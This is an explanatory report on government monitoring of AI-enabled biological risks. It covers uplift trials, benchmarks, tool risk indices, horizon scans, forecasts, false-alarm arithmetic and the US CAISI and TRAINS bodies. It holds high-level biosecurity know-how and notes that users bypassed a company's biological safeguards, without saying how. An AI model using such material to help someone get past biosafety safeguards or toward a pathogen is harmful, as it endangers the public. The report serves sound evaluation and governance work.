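# Government forums for monitoring AI-enabled biological risks, and what adaptive governance requires

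## What are AI-enabled biological risks, and why watch them continuously?

AI-enabled biological risks are the added chances, due to artificial intelligence, that someone makes a harmful biological agent, such as a virus, a bacterium or a toxin, or releases one, deliberately or by accident. Specialists call protection against deliberate misuse biosecurity and protection against laboratory accidents biosafety. The software that could add to these risks is dual-use, meaning it can be used for good or harm, because researchers also use it to design vaccines, look for drugs and follow how viruses evolve. A government that wants to limit the harm without losing the medical benefits has to know what the tools can currently do. That changes from year to year, and many of the people who know work outside government.

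One proposed remedy is a standing forum where officials meet the people who build the tools and the biologists who study misuse. It would be a permanent body with fixed members, a mandate and a secretariat. The current proposal dates from an October 2023 report by the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a US non-profit security organisation. Knowing what the tools are and how far a computer design is from a physical threat helps explain why NTI asked for such a body.

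### Two kinds of tool

A large language model (LLM), such as ChatGPT or Claude, is a general-purpose AI model that learns mainly from text and can answer questions, write code and operate other software. A biological design tool learns from biological data, such as protein structures or DNA sequences, and predicts or designs proteins, genomes or other biological structures. Sandbrink (2023) introduced the term "biological design tools" in *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse* and argued that these tools and LLMs carry different risks.

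Sandbrink argues that LLMs mainly increase the number of people able to do harm. They can gather scattered knowledge, explain it in terms a novice understands, raise points the novice would not have known to ask about, and help when an experiment fails. His historical example is Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult whose attempts at biological weapons failed even though its lead scientist had a doctorate in virology and written protocols to follow. He suggests that tailored help with troubleshooting might have made a difference, but grants that the cult also failed for other reasons.

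Design tools mainly increase the severity of the worst possible harm. Their users tend to be trained scientists, who could already do much without them. Some biologists think evolution limits how dangerous a natural pathogen becomes, and deliberate design might escape that limit. States could also reconsider weapons they once found useless. The United States left the biological weapons it developed in the 1960s out of its war plans because they had a short shelf life and might have harmed its own troops. More predictable agents would weaken that reasoning.

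Together, the two families could give more people access to a higher level of harm, and Sandbrink sensibly singled out their interaction for close monitoring. Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, describe LLM-based systems that plan experiments and use specialist software, and they report that Claude has designed new proteins that laboratory tests then confirmed. The distinction between the two families is therefore now more useful for classifying risks than for classifying products. It still matters for policy, because a safeguard on a chatbot doesn't affect a design tool that a university group has posted online. For this reason, Halstead argues in *Managing Risks from AI-Enabled Biological Tools* that design tools will probably need their own policy response.

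### From a design to a physical agent

A biological design is a computer file, and it cannot infect anyone until someone builds it. Engineers of living systems work in a cycle of designing, building, testing and learning from the results. The National Academies' *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025) assessed what AI adds at each stage. It found the largest gain in design and some help in learning from data. It also found that AI does not necessarily remove the bottlenecks in building and testing, which happen in a laboratory.

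The first physical step is synthesis, which means making DNA or RNA to match a digital sequence. Scientists commonly order this material from specialist companies, many of which check the order and the customer, a practice called synthesis screening. Turning DNA into a working agent then takes materials, equipment and trained people, and most designs do not work as intended. A single protein is far simpler than a virus, yet specialists told Carter, Wheeler and colleagues (2023), for the NTI report *The Convergence of Artificial Intelligence and the Life Sciences*, that they counted a protein design tool as successful if 20 to 50 per cent of its designs met the intended criteria.

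Testing is the next obstacle, and it may be the most underrated. Scientists had the genome of the virus that causes COVID-19 early in the pandemic but, as Carter and colleagues point out, could not predict from it how the virus would spread or how ill it would make people. Those traits depend on many interacting genes, on the immune histories of the people exposed and on how populations behave. They are even harder to predict for a pathogen created with a design tool, because nobody has observed it in the world.

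All of these steps require laboratory skill. Much of it is tacit knowledge, which people rarely write down or cannot easily put into words. Sandbrink divides this knowledge into three kinds. The first is manual skill, such as steady pipetting, which a chatbot can do little to provide. The second consists of small adjustments to a procedure that nobody documented but that a person could explain. The third arises only when several specialities are combined. AI assistants could plausibly supply more of the second and third kinds, and laboratory robots may in time reduce the need for manual skill. Chan and colleagues cite experiments in which a robot successfully carried out a DNA assembly task using a script written by an LLM.

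In March 2025 the National Academies committee found that available AI tools could design simple biomolecules such as toxins, with harm probably confined to a local scale. The tools might also model some specific features related to how severe a disease an existing pathogen causes, though scarce data and the complexity of living systems limited them. None could design a virus from scratch. By August 2026, Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA* reported, Stanford University and the Arc Institute had announced AI-generated genomes for bacteriophages, viruses that infect bacteria and not humans, and sixteen of the designs worked. The researchers started from a small, thoroughly studied phage, so this falls well short of designing a virus from scratch. Chan and colleagues still found no published study in which AI designed a new human pathogen from end to end and a laboratory confirmed it. But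 the 2025 assessment alone no longer gives a complete picture.

### Why governments see little of the field

Only a few companies can afford to build the largest LLMs, but both industry and universities produce biological design tools, and Carter and colleagues judged many of the academic tools to be as good as or better than commercial ones. One survey cited by Chan and colleagues counted 1,107 AI-enabled biological tools across 76 countries, with almost as many released in 2023 and 2024 as in the previous four years combined. The survey examined 57 leading tools closely and found that 82.5 per cent had at least one open-source component, which anybody may copy and modify. Of the tools it classed as potentially dangerous, 61.5 per cent were fully open. It found no correlation between how open a tool was and how useful it might be for misuse, so developers do not seem to have been holding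 back the riskier ones.

Academic scientists have good reason to share their models, since others can then check their claims and build on them. Companies often keep their most impressive models and data private for commercial reasons. Neither practice helps officials much. They can inspect every part of an open tool but have no list of who is using it. The developer of a proprietary tool may know its users well, but the government may not know that the model exists.

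Regulators have looked to training computation as a shortcut for judging a model's capability, since it is a fair guide for general-purpose models and they can set a threshold on it. NTI's *Risky Business* explains why this fails for biological design tools. These tools have narrower purposes and training data, so a capable one may need far less computation than a leading chatbot and fall below the threshold.

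Even people with full access to a model need expertise to judge what its output means, and that expertise is split between two groups. AI developers know how their systems work, what changes are coming and which safeguards are practical. Biosecurity specialists know which capabilities would matter to an attacker and which only sound alarming. Carter and colleagues found that many academic developers lack the awareness, incentives and resources to put safeguards in place. Testing is also slow in biology. Jasper Götting of SecureBio, which evaluates AI models for biological risk, says in The Irish Times' *Artificial intelligence* that a jump in capability is easy to detect in computer security, but a comparable check in biology would typically need costly laboratory experiments. Some of those experiments would be too dangerous to run.

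US law does little to fill the gap. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* (2026), Congress has passed no law giving broad regulatory authority over AI in the biological sciences, and the new federal screening policy applies to DNA suppliers and their customers, not necessarily to the makers of AI tools. Some of what outsiders know therefore depends on what companies choose to disclose. In September 2026, Anthropic reported that people had bypassed its biological safeguards, including restrictions on access from certain regions. The company described them as working scientists and did not claim that they meant harm. The disclosure is useful, but officials cannot tell from it how often the same thing happens at companies that do not publish such reports.

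### The pacing problem

Legal scholars call the wider difficulty the pacing problem, in which technology changes faster than the rules meant to govern it. Marchant, Allenby and Herkert (2011) collected essays on it in *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and Legal-Ethical Oversight*. In the book's introduction, Andrew Askland uses privacy law as his example. Legislators write a rule for a technology as it exists at the time, and the technology then changes in ways the rule's concepts no longer describe. *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and the Law* distinguishes between problems whose rules no longer fit and problems with no meaningful oversight.

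Biosecurity has both outdated rules and missing ones. The outdated rules include export controls and DNA screening, which have relied heavily on lists of known agents or on similarity to known sequences. Sandbrink warned that such controls would cover less of the danger as design tools produced things unlike anything on a list. Rules are missing where an open design tool has no regulator.

Forecasts of AI progress have been poor, though better ones would ease the problem. Carter and colleagues recall that in 2017 AI experts expected language models to match human proficiency by 2050; by 2023 some estimates had moved to 2024. A legislature that had planned around the 2017 forecast would have thought it had three decades. Forecasts can also overestimate progress, and a strict rule written for a capability that never arrives would burden vaccine research with no benefit. Both kinds of error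 are reasons to check AI capabilities often and correct policies early.

### The 2023 proposal

NTI's team interviewed more than 30 specialists in AI, biology, biosecurity and technology governance, and brought many of them together in an online workshop in August 2023. The team did not seek consensus among them, and the six recommendations are the authors' own. Two of the recommendations concern institutions.

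The first is an international "AI-Bio Forum". It would bring together AI developers from companies and universities and biosecurity experts from government and civil society. They would meet regularly to share good practice on guardrails (safeguards built into or around AI models), identify new biological risks as AI advances, and develop resources that no single developer would produce alone. Carter and colleagues argued that safeguards need both biosecurity experts to judge the biological danger and developers to design something workable. They also described testing of models as "ad hoc and inconsistent". Finally, they warned that safety work can itself create information hazards, meaning true information whose spread could enable harm, because a detailed account of what a model must never reveal also shows people what to look for. They therefore wanted the forum to have a strategy for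 handling hazardous and confidential material.

Some interviewees wanted a formal international body like the International Atomic Energy Agency. Others thought AI was changing too fast, and touched too many sectors, for that kind of central oversight. A forum that sets norms and shares methods is more modest than an inspectorate and could start without a treaty. NTI later founded such a forum.

The other recommendation asks national governments for "a radically new, more agile approach" in which they monitor AI developments and the associated biological risks, draw on private-sector knowledge, and adjust policy quickly. The paper argues that ordinary regulation cannot keep up with the field, and that governments will write poor rules without the help of developers, who have to carry out many of the available safeguards. It suggests much shorter rule-making procedures, policy drafted jointly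 with outside AI experts, or explicit powers for nimble non-governmental bodies. It predicts that some of these experiments will fail, so it advises governments to try several, give each an expiry date, and evaluate the results.

A government forum for monitoring AI and biology takes its membership and regular meetings from the AI-Bio Forum, and its link to someone who can change policy from the national recommendation. Many of NTI's interviewees asked for something close to this when they urged governments to improve coordination, and the report gives secure forums that include outside experts as one way to do it.

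### If AI adds little, why keep watching?

Not everyone accepts that there is much to monitor. Some of NTI's interviewees said that LLMs add very little to what a patient person could already find with a search engine, and that a malicious actor would still lack the skills, materials and infrastructure. Sandbrink himself called the risks "still largely speculative" in 2023. Controlled trials have since given the sceptics some support. They found that LLMs helped novices little with laboratory work, but more with work done on a computer. David Relman, a microbiologist at Stanford, told the Financial Times in 2026 that scientists had not agreed on the level of risk, though he also described policymakers as unprepared.

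Batalis's *AI and Biorisk* raises a different objection, warning that attention to AI alone may draw effort away from basic gaps in biosecurity that exist with or without it. This objection deserves more weight than it usually gets, because the physical steps still limit misuse, and a control on synthesis or laboratory access works whether a design came from a model, a textbook or a colleague. *How to Defend Against AI-Designed Viruses*, written for War on the Rocks by someone who works on AI-assisted bioengineering, starts out less sceptical but reaches a similar position. It argues that current tools help moderately skilled people alter existing viruses but cannot invent new ones or replace the biological supply chain, so the core of any defence is readiness for pandemics of known viruses. A monitoring forum would be a poor use of money if it drew funds from that preparation.

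The claim that AI adds little becomes less reliable over time because it is based on particular models. SecureBio and RAND, a US research organisation, reviewed transcripts from a 2025 laboratory trial to find out why LLMs had not helped novices. According to the summary in Homeland Security Newswire, the models frequently gave incorrect advice, so missing hand skills were not the only barrier. Developers are working to reduce such errors. If the errors partly explain the result, the next generation of models may help novices more, though nobody can say in advance by how much. Guerra (2026), in *Newly created viruses are a warning*, therefore wants a layered defence in place before the dangerous capabilities are beyond dispute.

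The National Academies committee proposed that US agencies track biological data as well as models, since the data have to exist before a model can learn from them. AlphaFold, the best-known tool for predicting protein structure, depended on a public archive of about 200,000 experimentally determined structures. Under the proposal, agencies should evaluate whether models can predict or design the severity of a viral disease only if researchers assemble a dataset that links viral sequences to severity. The committee preferred this approach to restrictions based on predictions of future capability, and a sceptic could accept it without conceding that the danger is near.

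## What can a monitoring body measure?

Frequent checks on AI capabilities help only if somebody can measure those capabilities, and no single test shows how much AI adds to biological risk. A monitoring body can use six kinds of evidence: written tests of models, trials with human participants, ratings of biological design tools, horizon scans, expert forecasts, and companies' reports on how people use their models. These vary widely in cost and speed, and in how close they come to showing what a government wants to know, which is whether more people could now make something dangerous.

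### Written tests of models

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with known answers that researchers can put to any model. The best known in this field is the Virology Capabilities Test, which covers troubleshooting virology experiments. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, used it in a format where a model sees several statements and has to pick out all the true ones. Human experts averaged 22 per cent in the same format, with 15 to 30 minutes per question and any resource except an LLM or a colleague. An earlier study that Zhang and colleagues cite found that the leading reasoning model of the time outperformed 94 per cent of expert virologists, even within their own specialities.

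The great advantage of benchmarks is speed, because officials could run the same questions on every important model within days of its release and see whether scores had jumped. The questions need to stay private. A few of Zhang's participants found the exact questions of two public benchmarks posted online, and a model trained on web pages may have seen them too. The questions also need to get harder. NTI's *AIxBio Horizon Scan* (2026) reports that by April 2026 Anthropic had published a bioinformatics benchmark on which its Claude Mythos Preview model solved 30 per cent of the problems that a panel of human experts could not. Once models outperform experts, a threshold such as "as good as an expert" no longer distinguishes one model from another.

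A high score on the virology test shows that a model can produce the right answer when an expert has phrased the question. A novice may not know what to ask, and may not notice when the answer is wrong. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) raises this problem about the virology test and others like it. It also reports the largest public experiment on whether models with high scores help novices succeed in the laboratory.

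### Trials with people

Uplift is how much better people perform a task with an AI system than with the resources they would otherwise have. To measure it, researchers usually give some participants an LLM and the internet, give others the internet alone, and compare the results.

Hong and colleagues recruited 153 people with minimal laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, to work for eight weeks in the summer of 2025 in a fully equipped laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts. Their five tasks together modelled how scientists build a virus from a known genetic sequence, using a harmless virus in place of a dangerous one. The researchers set goals but gave no guidance, and participants had to choose the right materials from an inventory that also listed irrelevant ones. The LLM group could use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI without safety classifiers,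 the filters that normally catch dangerous requests.

Three of the tasks formed the core sequence. Four of the 77 people with LLMs completed it (5.2 per cent), against five of the 76 without (6.6 per cent). So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed an effect of LLMs. The team had planned for success rates of about 19 and 40 per cent. They calculated that, at the rates they actually saw, the trial had roughly a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of success. NTI reads the result as a sign that tacit knowledge is still a significant barrier. The low completion rate in both groups supports that reading much more than the lack of a significant difference between them does.

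After the event, the team pooled all five tasks in a statistical model. The central estimate was that LLM access multiplied success at a typical task of this kind by 1.42. If the model's assumptions hold, there is a 95 per cent probability that the true figure lies between 0.74 and 2.62. An adviser could therefore tell a minister that mid-2025 LLMs probably did not multiply a novice's success at such a task by more than about 2.6, and that some benefit was more likely than not, with an estimated probability of 85.5 per cent. The adviser could not say that LLMs had no effect or that they certainly helped, because the range runs from about a quarter fewer successes to more than twice as many.

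The width of the interval matters for policy. For the whole core sequence, the same model gave an estimate of 1.32 and an upper limit of 2.35. Applied to the internet group's 6.6 per cent success rate, the estimate implies that about 9 novices in 100 would succeed, and the upper limit implies more than 15. A government might reasonably be unconcerned by 9 but worried by 15, and the trial's results are consistent with both.

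Final success rates also don't show partial progress. At 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked, more people in the LLM group got past the step. The LLM group also kept human cells growing more often (69 per cent against 55), and did so about six days sooner. Even so, both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single LLM, perhaps because much laboratory technique is easier to watch than to read about. Participants did not have to obtain materials, set up a laboratory or join the separate steps into one project, as a real attempt would require.

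Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, ran a much smaller pilot with ten employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory who had no laboratory experience. Over about three days, the participants tried to make bacteria produce a precursor of insulin. Three of the five people with OpenAI's o1 model succeeded on their first attempt, compared with one of the five with only the internet. Ten people are too few to support a conclusion, as the team acknowledges, and experts stepped in when participants got stuck. The paper also reports a total of three successes in the control group after second attempts but describes only two.

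The pilot's observations are more useful than its statistical results. In preparatory sessions, a version of ChatGPT that used video and audio repeatedly told volunteers to press red buttons that the equipment did not have. The team argues that future studies should concentrate on observations like this instead of pursuing statistical significance. That is sensible advice for a pilot, but a body that has to judge whether this year's models help more than last year's will also need quantitative results.

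LLMs helped far more with in silico research, which is done entirely by computer. Zhang and colleagues gave 57 novices problems from eight sets of biology tasks, allowing up to 13 hours for the longest. LLM access raised their accuracy from about 5 per cent to over 17 per cent. That is between three and four times as high, though the paper describes it as 4.16 times more accurate, a figure that is actually an odds ratio. On three of the four benchmarks with expert scores, novices with LLMs did better than the experts.

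In that study, models working alone often beat the novices who were using them, so the participants were not getting everything the models could offer. The LLM group had no advantage on one long virology task where the researchers gave everybody the key scientific paper. This may mean that part of the uplift on other tasks simply came from finding the right source, although mistakes in how the researchers ran the virology task make its result hard to interpret. Only ten of the 57 participants did the written and multiple-choice tests, alternating between working with LLMs and without.

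Averaging these studies would be a mistake. Chan and colleagues warn against directly comparing uplift estimates from written tests with those from laboratory work. They want future evaluations to measure planning, troubleshooting and physical work separately, and to report results for each type of user. Reporting by user type matters because both laboratory trials used novices, so they provide little evidence of how much an LLM would help a trained biologist or an organised group, who can do more with the same advice.

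The models in all three studies are now old. Hong and colleagues published in February 2026, six months after their last session, and developers had released stronger models by then. Companies run their own trials before a release. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) lists one such trial, with uplift ratios of 2.53 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and 1.70 for Claude Sonnet 4. According to Zhang and colleagues, Anthropic's trials contributed to its decision to place Opus 4 under stricter safeguards. For Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, both from April 2026, NTI reports that the companies' evaluations pointed to meaningful uplift for users with some technical background, though not to the equivalent of expert help with novel catastrophic weapons. Some governments also test models before release. There is still no public laboratory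 trial of novices with 2026 models. The obvious course would be to repeat Hong's protocol at regular intervals with more participants, so that the results form a series.

### Ratings of biological design tools

Trials of chatbots reveal little about specialised design tools, and there are far too many of these tools to test one by one in a laboratory. RAND and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, therefore built a Global Risk Index to sort them. Zakaria (2026) describes the method in *Global Risk Index*. The team defined eight categories of tool, including protein engineering, vaccine design and the prediction of pathogen properties. It found 1,131 tools and narrowed them to 57 state-of-the-art ones. It then assessed these on factors such as misuse-relevant capabilities, maturity and how easily people could obtain them, and combined the results into a composite score.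 This appears to be the survey that Chan and colleagues cite, although they give a slightly lower starting total.

RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools* rated 13 of 57 tools Red, meaning high concern, several of them for capabilities such as predicting mutations that might help a pandemic pathogen escape immunity. Another 15 were rated Amber, which calls for case-by-case follow-up, and the remaining 29 needed no immediate action. The team deliberately picked the most advanced tools, so these proportions do not apply to biological AI tools as a whole.

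A rating is a judgement about what a tool might contribute to misuse, and a tool can be rated Red for something it does badly. NTI's scan found that biological foundation models, which learn general patterns from large amounts of DNA or protein data, are still poor at predicting the effects of viral mutations and at handling cases unlike their training data. Zakaria presents the index as a way to choose tools for deeper assessment. That is the right use for it, but the index would be weak grounds for restricting a tool.

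Outsiders also have trouble checking the ratings. *AI-enabled Biological Tool Policy Dashboard*, by Manlangit, Sorensen and colleagues, notes that the index does not disclose which tools the team assessed. There is a good argument for withholding the names, since a public list of the most worrying tools would be an information hazard. But a developer who would dispute a Red rating may never learn of it, and independent biologists cannot correct it. A body with vetted members could let some of them see the list.

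An index that scores tools one at a time can also miss what happens when people combine them. An AI agent is an LLM that plans a task and carries it out in many steps, using other software. Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), a brief from an industry body, focuses mainly on tools that contribute to biological design or experimental planning, especially when agents use them. Zakaria likewise argues that the risk changes fundamentally once a design tool is connected to a general-purpose model. A tool that once required a specialist may then require only a clear request, so its old availability rating would be too low.

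Most of the 57 tools had appeared in the 18 months before the research, so a list like this also goes out of date quickly. RAND is now developing a successor, the Risk Index Observatory, which it intends to update continuously. In the planned system, automated searches would find new tools, a specialised language model would read their technical descriptions and make a preliminary assessment, and human experts would review that assessment. The public would see summaries, and trusted government users would get the detail. RAND also plans a calculator that lets developers estimate the risk of their own tools, but says the calculator will not serve as a safety certificate.

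### Horizon scans

A horizon scan is a repeated, structured survey of new developments that tries to identify those that will matter. NTI publishes one on AI and biology every six months and explains the procedure in *AIxBio Horizon Scans*. Each scan starts from published research, preprints, model evaluations and credible company disclosures. NTI then consults roughly 10 to 20 experts from universities, industry and policy, some new each time and some invited back for continuity. Finally, a working group of the AIxBio Global Forum comments on the draft and identifies gaps.

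The latest scan, from spring 2026, described "steady, incremental progress" in biological tools. A new version of RFdiffusion, an open-source program for designing proteins, ran about ten times faster than the previous one. Coding agents had made computational biology more accessible because researchers could describe an analysis and let the agent write and correct the program. But some experts had noticed a pause in efforts to connect LLMs to outside biological tools, and NTI suggests that Anthropic and OpenAI may have become more cautious. Laboratory automation was advancing unevenly. GPT-5 had designed and run 36,000 experiments with Ginkgo Bioworks, a biotechnology company, but automated laboratories could still handle only set workflows, not the range of tasks a human researcher performs.

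NTI also found that companies were increasingly keeping their best data and models to themselves. This may prevent some misuse, but it also means that a scan based on publications and interviews will cover less of the most advanced work, and the experts who know most about that work may be unable to discuss it.

The spring scan shows the main limit of a six-month cycle. Its research ended on 1 April, before the releases of Claude Mythos Preview on 8 April and GPT-5.5 on 23 April. NTI rightly added a supplement under the heading "Step-Changes in Frontier LLM Capabilities". It describes a jump, mostly in cybersecurity but with gains in biology as well, whereas the main text describes steady progress. Any government that copies the method should plan for updates between editions, at least for LLMs.

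It is also hard to judge whether a horizon scan's predictions were accurate. *AIxBio Horizon Scan Winter 2025-2026* (Teran, 2026), which drew on 21 experts, predicted significant improvements within 6 to 18 months in how AI agents work with biological tools. The spring edition reports that the trajectory has continued largely as expected, despite the pause its own experts noticed. Neither edition attaches probabilities to its predictions, and almost any outcome could count as "significant". The winter edition's record of where the experts disagreed is more useful, because officials can commission work to settle those disagreements. Some experts regarded models that generate genomes as revolutionary, while others found them underwhelming. Some thought biology already had enough data and needed only better algorithms, while others considered the data too messy for that.

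### Expert forecasts

In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters about AI and biological risk. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* reports that the median expert put the annual chance of a human-caused epidemic that kills 100,000 people at 0.3 per cent. The estimate rose to 1.5 per cent if LLMs reached several capabilities, including matching a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test. The increase is more informative than either figure alone because it shows which capabilities the experts would treat as a warning.

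Forecasts of those capabilities have been wrong in both directions. Parry, Williams and colleagues note in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* that benchmark scores have risen faster than most forecasters expected in the near term. The virology condition may already be nearly met. A model that outperforms 94 per cent of individual virologists may not match a top team, but the gap cannot be large. If the condition is nearly met, the experts' answers imply that their estimates should now be nearer the higher figure.

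For laboratory work, forecasters erred in the opposite direction and overestimated success. Before Hong and colleagues had results, Parry's team asked 77 people to predict them. The median forecast was that 12 per cent of the internet group and 27 per cent of the LLM group would complete the core sequence. The actual figures were 6.6 and 5.2 per cent. The 17 virologists were the least accurate, forecasting 30 and 40 per cent. Superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions on many subjects, came closest with 8 and 16 per cent. Perhaps the virologists had forgotten how hard their work is for a beginner. One forecasting exercise with 17 virologists cannot prove much about virologists in general, but the result is a reason to include proven forecasters on any panel that a government consults.

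The trial changed people's estimates slightly. Of the 65 people who answered a second survey, 26 lowered their estimate of the chance of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3 to 0.2 per cent. When Parry's team asked them to imagine a later trial in which LLMs raised success fivefold, the median was 0.7 per cent. Respondents also made forecasts that a repeat of the trial could check. They expected 7 per cent of the LLM group to succeed if it were repeated in 2026, and 11 per cent in 2030.

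Nobody can check the outbreak estimates in the same way. The middle half of the original answers ranged from 0.005 to 1 per cent, a 200-fold difference, and a 2028 without an outbreak would be consistent with every answer. The range narrowed in the second survey, but by then the forecasters had seen one another's answers as well as the trial results, so their estimates may have converged without becoming more accurate. Forecasts are best for questions that will have an answer soon, such as next year's benchmark scores. A probability of catastrophe should be labelled as informed opinion when it is presented to a minister.

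### What companies learn from their users

Users of a released model choose their own tasks, unlike participants in a trial, who do what the researchers ask. Often only the developer can see what those users are doing. Developers can search usage with automated classifiers, have staff investigate suspicious accounts, and publish what they find. In September 2026, Anthropic reported that working scientists had bypassed its safeguards, which no benchmark or trial could have revealed.

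The same report shows that bypassing a safeguard is a poor indicator of intent. This may be because safeguards often block legitimate work, as NTI's interviewees suggested. A researcher with a deadline and a refused request has an ordinary reason to look for a way round. NTI's experts also said that scientists mostly use LLMs as thought partners, to summarise literature and sharpen questions. Someone with bad intentions could well start with the same requests.

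Companies can report only the misuse they detect, and they usually cannot see what a user later does in a laboratory. Their logs also don't cover open models, including many of the design tools in the Global Risk Index. Most importantly, reports of individual cases lack a denominator. If a company describes three cases one year and nine the next, misuse may have tripled, or the company may have improved its detection. Officials could learn much more if every company reported how many conversations its classifiers flagged, how many a person reviewed, and how many the reviewer judged harmful.

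Independent studies offer a partial check. In Zhang's trial, 89.6 per cent of participants with LLMs gave no sign of difficulty with the models' safeguards. This figure is based on participants' written accounts of using mid-2025 models, so it is not a bypass rate. It is still much less reassuring than a low number of published incidents would be.

### Most alarms will be false

Ratings and usage classifiers share a statistical problem, which arises whenever somebody searches for something rare. Take an invented example. A monitoring body reviews 200 new tools a year, and two of them are of real concern. Its screening test catches 90 per cent of the tools that are of concern and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the rest. On average, the year would look like this:

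| | Of real concern | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 1.8 | 9.9 | 11.7 |
| Not flagged | 0.2 | 188.1 | 188.3 |
| Total | 2 | 198 | 200 |

Only about two of the test's roughly 12 alarms are real, even though the test sounds accurate. There are 99 harmless tools for every dangerous one, so wrongly flagging 5 per cent of the harmless tools produces more alarms than correctly flagging 90 per cent of the dangerous ones. If each alarm led directly to a restriction, about 85 per cent of the restrictions would fall on harmless tools, many of them probably useful in medicine. An alarm should therefore trigger a review, and the body needs enough staff to review all 12.

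If a proper review takes two specialists three weeks (another invented figure), twelve reviews would take 72person-weeks, or the full working time of about one and a half people for a year, on top of the initial screening of 200 tools. Ten of the twelve reviews would clear harmless tools, but all twelve would be needed to find the two harmful ones. A body with staff for only two or three reviews would leave most alarms unexamined, without knowing which ones mattered. The workload also grows with the number of tools. Applied to all 1,131 tools on the Global Risk Index's long list, the same test would produce more than 50 false alarms.

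The second stage needs different evidence from the first. If the reviewers also had a 90 per cent catch rate and a 5 per cent error rate, and their mistakes were unrelated to those of the first test, about two tools a year would still be flagged, roughly three-quarters of them correctly. But if both stages relied on the developer's description of the tool, their mistakes would tend to be the same, and the second stage would add little. Reviewers should run the tool themselves where this is safe, with a biologist to judge the output and somebody who understands the model.

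Adding a second stage also raises the number of dangerous tools missed every five years from one to nearly two on average, because reviewers will sometimes clear a tool that the first test rightly flagged. Random spot checks would not help much, since a sample of ten unflagged tools would have about a 1 per cent chance of including a dangerous one. It would be more productive to reassess a tool when its developer releases a new version or when somebody connects it to an agent.

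Real monitoring bodies have a harder task than the one in the example, because they don't know their own error rates. They can estimate their false alarms by counting how many flagged tools reviewers later clear. It is much harder to measure the share of dangerous tools they catch, which was 90 per cent in the example. They would need a set of tools that everyone agrees are dangerous, and no such set exists.

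## Which governments have set up monitoring bodies?

The United States, the United Kingdom, the European Union and China all have official bodies that follow AI, biological risk or both. Most consist of officials or appointed experts, and very few include both biosecurity specialists and the people who build the AI tools, as NTI proposed. The bodies can be compared by who sits on them, what access they have to models and data, what they produce, what power they have, and what the public knows of their results. Access deserves the closest attention because a body that can examine only released models learns of a new capability at the same time as everyone else, including anyone who wants to misuse it.

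### CAISI and the TRAINS Taskforce

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), is the main American tester of AI models. It began as the U.S. AI Safety Institute, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick re-established it under its present name in June 2025. It leads the interagency Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) Taskforce, which the AI Safety Institute founded on 20 November 2024.

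According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*, the taskforce's founding members came from the Defense Department (including the National Security Agency), the Energy Department and ten of its national laboratories, the Department of Homeland Security, and the National Institutes of Health (NIH). By May 2026, more than ten agencies were taking part.

This membership gives the taskforce expertise that few companies could match. The Energy Department's laboratories have long experience of weapons science, and one of them, Los Alamos, ran the small trial in which novices worked with OpenAI's o1 model. Officials with security clearances can, in principle, compare a model's answers with classified knowledge of past weapons programmes. But the taskforce has to divide its attention among biology, nuclear and radiological security, cybersecurity, critical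 infrastructure and conventional military capabilities, and NIH was the only health agency on the founding list.

The members develop new tests and benchmarks together, assess national security risks, and run red-teaming exercises, in which testers act as attackers. They need a developer's consent to test its model before release. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI covering pre-release evaluations and joint research. CAISI had also renegotiated its earlier partnerships to fit the commerce secretary's directives and the Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025.

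Early access to models gives government testers an advantage. NTI's horizon scan could cover Claude Mythos Preview only in a supplement, but a government tester with access before its release could have warned other agencies in advance.

CAISI's weakness is that its agreements are voluntary and it has no power to stop a release if it finds a problem. The terms can also change with the government's priorities, as the renegotiation shows. NIST's two announcements describe the work that CAISI and the taskforce will do but contain no findings about biology. Information hazards make some secrecy unavoidable, but CAISI could safely publish how many models it had tested for biological risk and how often a developer changed something as a result.

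In *Biosecurity Guide to the AI Action Plan*, written for the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, Melissa Hopkins argues that CAISI should focus its testing on risks that could cause a pandemic. Officials would start with the outcomes they most want to prevent, identify the capabilities that could lead to them, and only then build the tests. She points out that the leading companies already run dozens of broad and expensive biological evaluations, which a government body would struggle to sustain. A programme aimed only at pandemics would give little attention to toxins, which AI tools can already help to design, but that seems acceptable for a small team because toxins would probably do only local harm.

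Hopkins also wants CAISI to evaluate models other than chatbots, such as Evo 2, one of the DNA models behind the AI-generated bacteriophage genomes. Evo 2 has 40 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and took about 2.25 × 10²⁴ calculations to train, which made it the largest biological model when she wrote. It is smaller than the leading chatbots, but its training data may give it more worrying biological abilities. She proposes that CAISI choose such models by their training data, generality and how easily they connect to other systems, as well as by size, and then offer the developers an evaluation.

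She expected very few models to qualify. RAND's index rated 13 tools Red, so the true number may be somewhat higher, but still small enough for a government team to handle. Persuading the developers would be harder. A large AI company has lawyers and policy staff to negotiate an agreement with CAISI, but a university group that has already posted its model online has less to gain from one, and by then it is too late to test the model before release.

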